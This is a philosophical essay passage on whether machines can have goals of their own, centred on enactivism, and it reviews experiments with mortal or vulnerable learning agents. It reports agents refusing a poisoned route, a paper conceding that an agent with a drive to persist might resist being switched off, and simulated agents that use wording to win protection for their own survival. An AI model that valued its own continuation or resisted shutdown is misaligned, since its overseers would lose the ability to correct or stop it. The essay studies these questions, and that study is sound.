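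Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a zone of deadly poison. The share that obeyed fell from 100% without the poison to 33% with it. An agent that expected to die before reaching the treasure would have turned back even if it cared only about the treasure. To separate this motive from valuing survival for its own sake, the poison would have to take effect only after the agent had handed the treasure over. An agent that valued survival only as a means of delivering the treasure would then make the trip. One that still refused would have some other reason to stay alive, or would be imitating people who do.

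## Whether only a mortal being can have goals of its own

An agent that refuses to cross a poisoned zone may only be imitating people, who would lose something by crossing it. An influential view in philosophy and biology is that machines never have goals of their own, whatever they do, because they have nothing to lose.

### From Jonas to enactivism

The philosopher Hans Jonas developed the idea in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), partly in reply to engineers who explained purpose as feedback. A homing torpedo senses a ship, steers towards it and corrects its course, so on their account it has a purpose. Jonas objected that a torpedo exists whether or not it is running, whereas a mouse exists only as long as it keeps breathing, digesting and repairing itself. The mouse's atoms come and go, but its form lasts by continually taking in new matter. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom",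 because an organism doesn't depend on any particular atoms but needs a supply of them.

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described this self-renewal more exactly and named it autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". An autopoietic system continually produces its own parts, including the boundary between it and its surroundings. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than its own parts. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) call self-producing systems precarious because each of their processes would break down without the others.

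Autopoiesis alone provides only a crude standard of good and bad. Suppose a cell dies if its energy falls below 2 units. It is just as autopoietic at 3 units as at 9, so by this standard a fall from 9 to 3 does it no harm. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added a requirement he called adaptivity. An adaptive system registers when it is nearing the limit of what it can survive and acts to change direction before reaching it. A bacterium does this when it swims towards sugar and away from poison.

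In *Mind in Life* (2007), Evan Thompson worked these ideas into a broad theory of life and mind, an approach its supporters call enactivism. On this view, sugar is food only in relation to something that needs it, so nothing was good or bad until there were living things.

### The argument against machine goals

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, turned the theory into a criticism of robotics. The argument runs as follows:

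- A goal belongs to a system only if outcomes matter to that system.
- Outcomes matter only to something that can cease to exist and works to prevent it.
- Present machines do not work to keep themselves in existence.
- Their goals therefore belong to the people who make or use them.

Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot with two inputs, standing for hunger and thirst, that affect what it does. They think it is misleading to say that the robot wants a drink. A programmer could rename the thirst input "boredom" without changing anything about the robot, whereas a mouse without water dies whatever anyone calls its condition. They add that a robot whose battery runs out is still the same robot. The objection about renaming also applies to Keramati and Gutkin's drive-based rewards.

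Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, applies the argument to software. An algorithm gets its instructions, objective, data and computer from people, so Jaeger concludes that it always acts on somebody's behalf. People can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it works. In a cell, by contrast, the program and the machinery make each other, because genes specify the enzymes that read and copy them.

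### Whether outcomes can matter only to the mortal

Saying that an outcome matters to a system could mean that the system feels something about it, or only that the outcome is good or bad for the system. Enactivists can't rely on the first meaning when they discuss bacteria. Jaeger says that natural agency requires neither cognition nor intention. In *Self-Concern Across Scales*, Sims (2022) uses "self-concern" for a system's tendency to keep itself going, and says that it doesn't involve beliefs, desires or self-awareness.

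If "matter" means only "be good or bad for", the argument is partly a proposal about how to use the phrase "its own goal". Bennett's test for having a goal, for example, is whether the goal unifies varied behaviour, and the test doesn't require any benefit to the system. Someone who prefers that test can reject the proposal without getting any fact about the machine wrong.

Precariousness is not enough to give something goals. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it and goes out if the wax runs low, but nobody thinks it wants wax. Jaeger answers that a flame, unlike a cell, doesn't build the structures that direct its own energy. Di Paolo could add that a flame does nothing to save itself when it is about to go out. Both answers are fair, but a robot can detect that its power is low and act to restore it.

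It is less clear whether precariousness is necessary. In Greek myth, Prometheus can't die, and an eagle eats his liver every day. If the story makes sense, the eagle's arrival matters to him even though his existence is not at risk. An enactivist can answer that a story may make sense even if its events are impossible, and that a body that keeps regrowing its liver still has needs.

But suppose a treatment made a novelist unable to die. It is hard to believe she would stop caring how her book turned out. An enactivist could still claim that she cares only because she used to be mortal. Mortality would then help explain how caring begins, but a being could go on caring once it was no longer mortal.

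Froese and Ziemke acknowledge that their claim about precariousness and meaning doesn't follow by logical necessity, and they ask readers to judge it by how coherent the resulting theory is. That is a reasonable way to defend a theory, but it gives someone with a different, equally coherent theory of goals no reason to change their mind.

Jonas's contrast between machines that can rest and organisms that can't also has exceptions. Tardigrades, tiny animals that live in moss and water, can dry out, survive for years with their metabolism at or near a standstill, and become active again when wetted. A dried tardigrade does almost nothing to maintain itself, much like a robot that is switched off. If the animal has goals again once it revives, then being able to stop and restart doesn't show that a system lacks goals while it is running.

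### Dying for a cause

Sims describes an organism's other tasks as organised around maintaining itself. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades doesn't fit this description well. Neither do Pacific salmon, which stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to offspring, relatives or other members of the species, and says that suicide takes considerable effort because it goes against the survival instinct.

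Jaeger's explanation works for salmon, but it appeals to what natural selection favoured in their ancestors. Elsewhere he says that an organism's goals come from its own organisation, whereas a machine's come from outside. If selection, which no salmon chose, can give a salmon a goal of its own, he needs to explain why training can't do the same for a machine. He could answer that selection, unlike training, produced something that maintains itself, but the salmon stops maintaining itself to pursue this goal.

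A better enactivist reply is that mortality makes caring possible without making survival the only thing anyone cares about. The soldier is mortal, so he is not a counterexample to this claim. But his case makes the claim harder to argue for, because if a goal can completely override survival, it is less obvious why the goal had to depend on survival at all.

### A robot that earns its electricity

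Suppose a robot cleans offices for money and pays for its own charging. By Froese and Ziemke's standard it doesn't have goals of its own, because it would still be the same robot if its battery went flat. Now suppose it forgets everything it has learned when it loses power, so that running out of money would destroy all that distinguishes it from other robots of the same model. It would then have something to lose, but it still wouldn't produce its own parts.

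Suppose the machine also spends its wages on spare parts and fits them itself, and after ten years it has replaced every original part. Its work now pays for the parts it needs to keep working. The parts come from elsewhere, but people can't make their own vitamin C either, so relying on outside supplies can't disqualify it from having goals of its own.

Froese and Ziemke could accept such a machine in principle. Their rule for designers requires a system to generate its own identity "at some level of description", which allows for something other than living cells. Sims also thinks that machines might need only processes that function like those of living things. He would want the robot's parts to share a common fate, as organs do, whereas in most robots a broken wheel doesn't harm the camera.

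Jaeger would probably still deny that the robot had goals of its own if an ordinary computer controlled it, because the program would be separate from the hardware and somebody could restart a copy elsewhere. But a mouse would still be hungry if a laboratory had stored a perfect copy of it, so it is hard to see why a copy should make the difference.

Froese and Ziemke do have a good reply to Paul Bourgine and John Stewart's looser standard, under which a robot is cognitive if it uses its sensors to keep moving around a table without falling off. Froese and Ziemke point out that an experimenter could add a rule that the robot must stay on one half of the table. The robot would then stop being cognitive when it crossed the middle, although crossing makes no difference to the robot. The reply doesn't apply to the office cleaner, which would lose its memory if it ran out of money, regardless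 of anyone's rules.

Kiverstein and colleagues report that machines that physically produce themselves have proved difficult to build. They favour Di Paolo's alternative of building robots with self-sustaining habits. For example, if the connections in a robot's controller weaken when unused, and circling a lamp uses the same connections that make the robot circle, the habit lasts only as long as the robot keeps practising it. Kiverstein and colleagues think that such self-sustaining patterns can ground goals much as metabolism does.

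In this proposal, the thing that can perish is the habit, and the robot that has it could last for ever. If such habits can ground goals, a being doesn't have to be mortal to have goals of its own.

### Whose goals a machine has

Even if a machine can't own its goals, they don't necessarily belong to its maker. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces may keep taking them while it loses the game. Its designer wanted it to win, so taking pieces isn't the designer's goal. If enactivists are right, the program doesn't own that goal either. Yet anyone predicting its moves should assume that it is trying to take pieces. Jaeger says that an algorithm either acts on behalf of an agent or does not act at all, which rules out a goal that nobody intended.

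A goal can be one's own even if someone else supplied it. A girl gets her appetite from her parents' genes, and perhaps her ambition to be a doctor from their encouragement, but the appetite and the ambition are hers. Enactivists can say that she differs from a machine because she is alive, but then their argument depends entirely on the claim about life, not on where the machine's goals came from.

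Froese seems to have changed his position. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, 2026) cites later work in which he argues that leading language models have a non-biological form of sense-making, the enactive term for finding significance in one's surroundings. On this account, technology gives them a kind of body.

### Ownership and competence

A machine might reliably reach a goal even if the goal belonged to somebody else, just as a locksmith can open a safe without caring what is in it. Froese and Ziemke mainly want to model natural minds accurately, and they say that the limitation they describe might not matter to engineers.

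Jaeger makes the stronger claim that algorithms can handle only three of the seven abilities he thinks general intelligence requires: reasoning, solving problems, and learning. The other four are using common sense, setting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguity, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. An algorithm operates in what he calls a small world, which its code and data define completely. Organisms live in a large world, where problems aren't defined in advance. To define a problem, an agent has to pick out what is relevant, which leads to the same kind of regress that Dreyfus saw in written rules.

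According to Jaeger, even a bacterium avoids this regress, because it has evolved mechanisms that distinguish food from poison. But if selection can stop the regress by building in the right sensitivity, training can too.

Jaeger's claim about ambiguity also fits poorly with what software now does. People give software agents loosely worded programming tasks, and an agent often has to work out what the person wanted before it can start. It sometimes gets this wrong, as human contractors do. Setting a final goal for oneself may be different from interpreting a request, but an agent that can't do that may still be very good at achieving the goals it has.

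### Life and consciousness

People easily confuse Jaeger's argument with one about consciousness by the neuroscientist Anil Seth. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. He thinks the brain's most basic predictions are about the state of the body and help keep it alive, and that emotions and moods are how this regulation feels from the inside. He also doubts that a brain's computations can be separated from its living material the way a program can be separated from a computer. If they can't, even a perfect simulation of a brain might have no experiences, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.

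Seth distinguishes consciousness from intelligence and expects that machines could become much more intelligent without becoming conscious. His view therefore implies no limit on how well a machine can pursue goals, unless some tasks require consciousness. If he is right, a machine might one day run a hospital well without feeling anything about whether the patients lived. People who think a goal must involve felt concern would say the machine had no goals of its own, even though the lack of feeling made no difference to the patients' care.

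### Whether having something to lose makes agents more capable

Some researchers make a practical case for vulnerable machines. Sims quotes Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, who ask whether an agent deserves to be called intelligent if it follows orders so blindly that it endangers itself and can't carry out later ones. Sims's own example is a machine that recognises threatening dogs 99% of the time but doesn't get out of their way.

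These examples show only that self-protection helps an agent achieve other goals. Being vulnerable may also teach an agent things it would not otherwise learn.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, which Damasio co-wrote, expresses this idea in terms of reinforcement learning. Its framework differs from the usual one by making the agent's sensors, actuators and policy part of the environment, so a shortage of food might blur the agent's sight. An agent is vulnerable to the extent that such changes make it more likely to end up in an absorbing state. It is mortal if no outside reset will bring it back from some absorbing states.

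The paper argues that an agent in this position should try to keep its options open over the long term. The paper measures options by empowerment, which is roughly how much the agent's actions can influence what happens later. In a world without randomness, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent could reach in a given number of steps. A mouse that could be in any of eight places three steps from now has an empowerment of 3 bits. If the mouse is dead, or in a trap where it can't move, only one state is possible and its empowerment is 0. An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore avoid death and places that are hard to leave.

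According to the paper, an agent that tries to keep its options open for a long time has to understand what causes what, which should help it in unfamiliar situations. It should also learn to look after other agents, because they affect its options. The paper acknowledges that an agent with a drive to persist might resist being switched off, but suggests that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous.

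The paper cites several experiments by others but reports none of its own. In one set, agents tried to maximise the variety of their future states and actions, with no reward for surviving. They headed straight for food when their energy was low and explored otherwise. This supports the claim that an agent can learn to avoid death by keeping its options open. In other experiments, agents that used their internal bodily state to choose between policies did better than standard agents, especially in complex environments. This is evidence that bodily information is useful, but an agent could have it without being mortal.

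The evidence about care partly counts against the theory. In one experiment that the paper cites, two agents each had to keep their own internal state in balance to survive. Agents that could see their partner's state did not help unless the partner's need was also part of their own drive, and therefore of their reward. Being vulnerable together was therefore not enough to produce care. None of the cited results, as the paper describes them, compares mortal agents with otherwise identical immortal ones to see which cope better with new situations.

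### Networks that depend on their own answers

In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven came closer to testing the practical claim. They trained neural networks to classify pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. A wrong answer usually affects only a network's score. In their design, the picture and the network's classification of it could also change the network's learning rate, so its ability to keep learning depended on its own answers. They then kept changing which label went with which kind of picture. The vulnerable networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

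The result gives some support to the idea that vulnerability is useful, but a changing learning rate alone may explain it. A network benefits from such a rate when labels keep changing, and an engineer could provide one without making the network depend on its own answers. A comparison with ordinary networks whose learning rate rises with their errors would help show whether vulnerability itself makes the difference.

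### A mortal agent that asks for protection

Chen and Chen built a simulated agent that starts with 350 units of health. Its health can only fall, and when it reaches zero the agent is permanently gone. In each encounter, a partner asks the agent for something. The agent can refuse silently, refuse but appeal for protection, answer and appeal, or answer and propose protection as a fair exchange.

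Unless its partner protects it, a healthy agent loses about 4 units to ageing in each encounter, and an agent close to death loses nearly twice as much. An agent loses nothing more by refusing silently, 0.25 units by making an appeal alone, and 1.75 units by answering with either kind of request. A healthy agent therefore does better by answering than by staying silent only if answering brings at least a 44% chance of protection, since 44% of 4 is about 1.75.

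Partners respond to an agent's wording, and in one population they mostly protect an agent that answers a polite request with an appeal and a businesslike request with an offer of exchange. In another population, the preferences are reversed. Over 60 encounters, the agents learned their own population's pattern and applied it to new questions from strangers. Agents that used what they had learned about wording and individual partners lived about 1.5 rounds longer than agents that ignored those differences, a gain of 5% to 6%.

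To find out what mortality contributed, Chen and Chen took two batches of 200 trained agents and continued each agent's life in three versions.

| Version | Health | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Mortal | Damage adds up until the agent dies | Expected remaining life |
| Reset | Damage occurs, but health returns to its earlier level before the next encounter | Points for protection, minus the cost of its actions |
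| Invulnerable | Never changes | The same points |

The reset agents still preferred the suitable kind of request. Their preference was about 0.2, where 0 means no preference, close to that of the trained agents before the split. The mortal agents' choices depended more on their health, but only by about 0.017 on a scale from 0 (the same choices) to 1 (completely different ones). Over 40 further turns, the mortal agents lived about one turn longer by using what they had learned. The reset agents gained extra points by doing so, but it had no lasting effect on their health.

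Chen and Chen correctly conclude that language affects the agent's future life only when damage persists, but this follows largely from the design, because damage can't carry over if the program removes it after every turn. The experiment also can't show whether mortality helps an agent learn. All three versions started from agents that had already learned as mortals, and the mortal agents then pursued a different score from the others. A fairer test would train mortal and resettable agents from the beginning and give both the same problems.

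Chen and Chen acknowledge that they tested only one configuration, with scripted partners and four possible actions. The agent's health is a single number that never recovers, and the agent starts with an accurate model of how its body works. They also say the agent doesn't produce itself as living things do, so it falls short of the enactive standard.

### Learning from failures that cost nothing

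Most reinforcement learners can die repeatedly. When a simulated agent dies, it loses only the rewards it could still have earned in that run, and it carries everything it has learned, including what killed it, into the next one.

Suppose a building has ten doors, of which one is the only exit and another opens onto an empty lift shaft. A robot that tries the doors in random order has an even chance of falling down the shaft before it finds the exit. A mortal robot that falls can't try again, but a simulated one remembers the door and can avoid it on later runs. AlphaGo Zero could likewise lose games against itself without being harmed.

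Evolution had something similar to resets. A mouse is born cautious partly because many other mice died while the lineage survived. Animals' competence is therefore poor evidence that a single mortal learner would do better than one that can start again.

Resets require a simulation, which can leave out real dangers. An agent that has always been able to start again may also be careless with things that can't be replaced. Designers can reduce this risk by penalizing irreversible damage, without putting the agent's own existence at stake.

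Trainee pilots also learn from simulator crashes, which do them no harm. An enactivist could reply that a trainee takes the simulator seriously only because she will one day fly a real plane. A program doesn't need that motive to learn, because training changes its behaviour whether or not it takes anything seriously.
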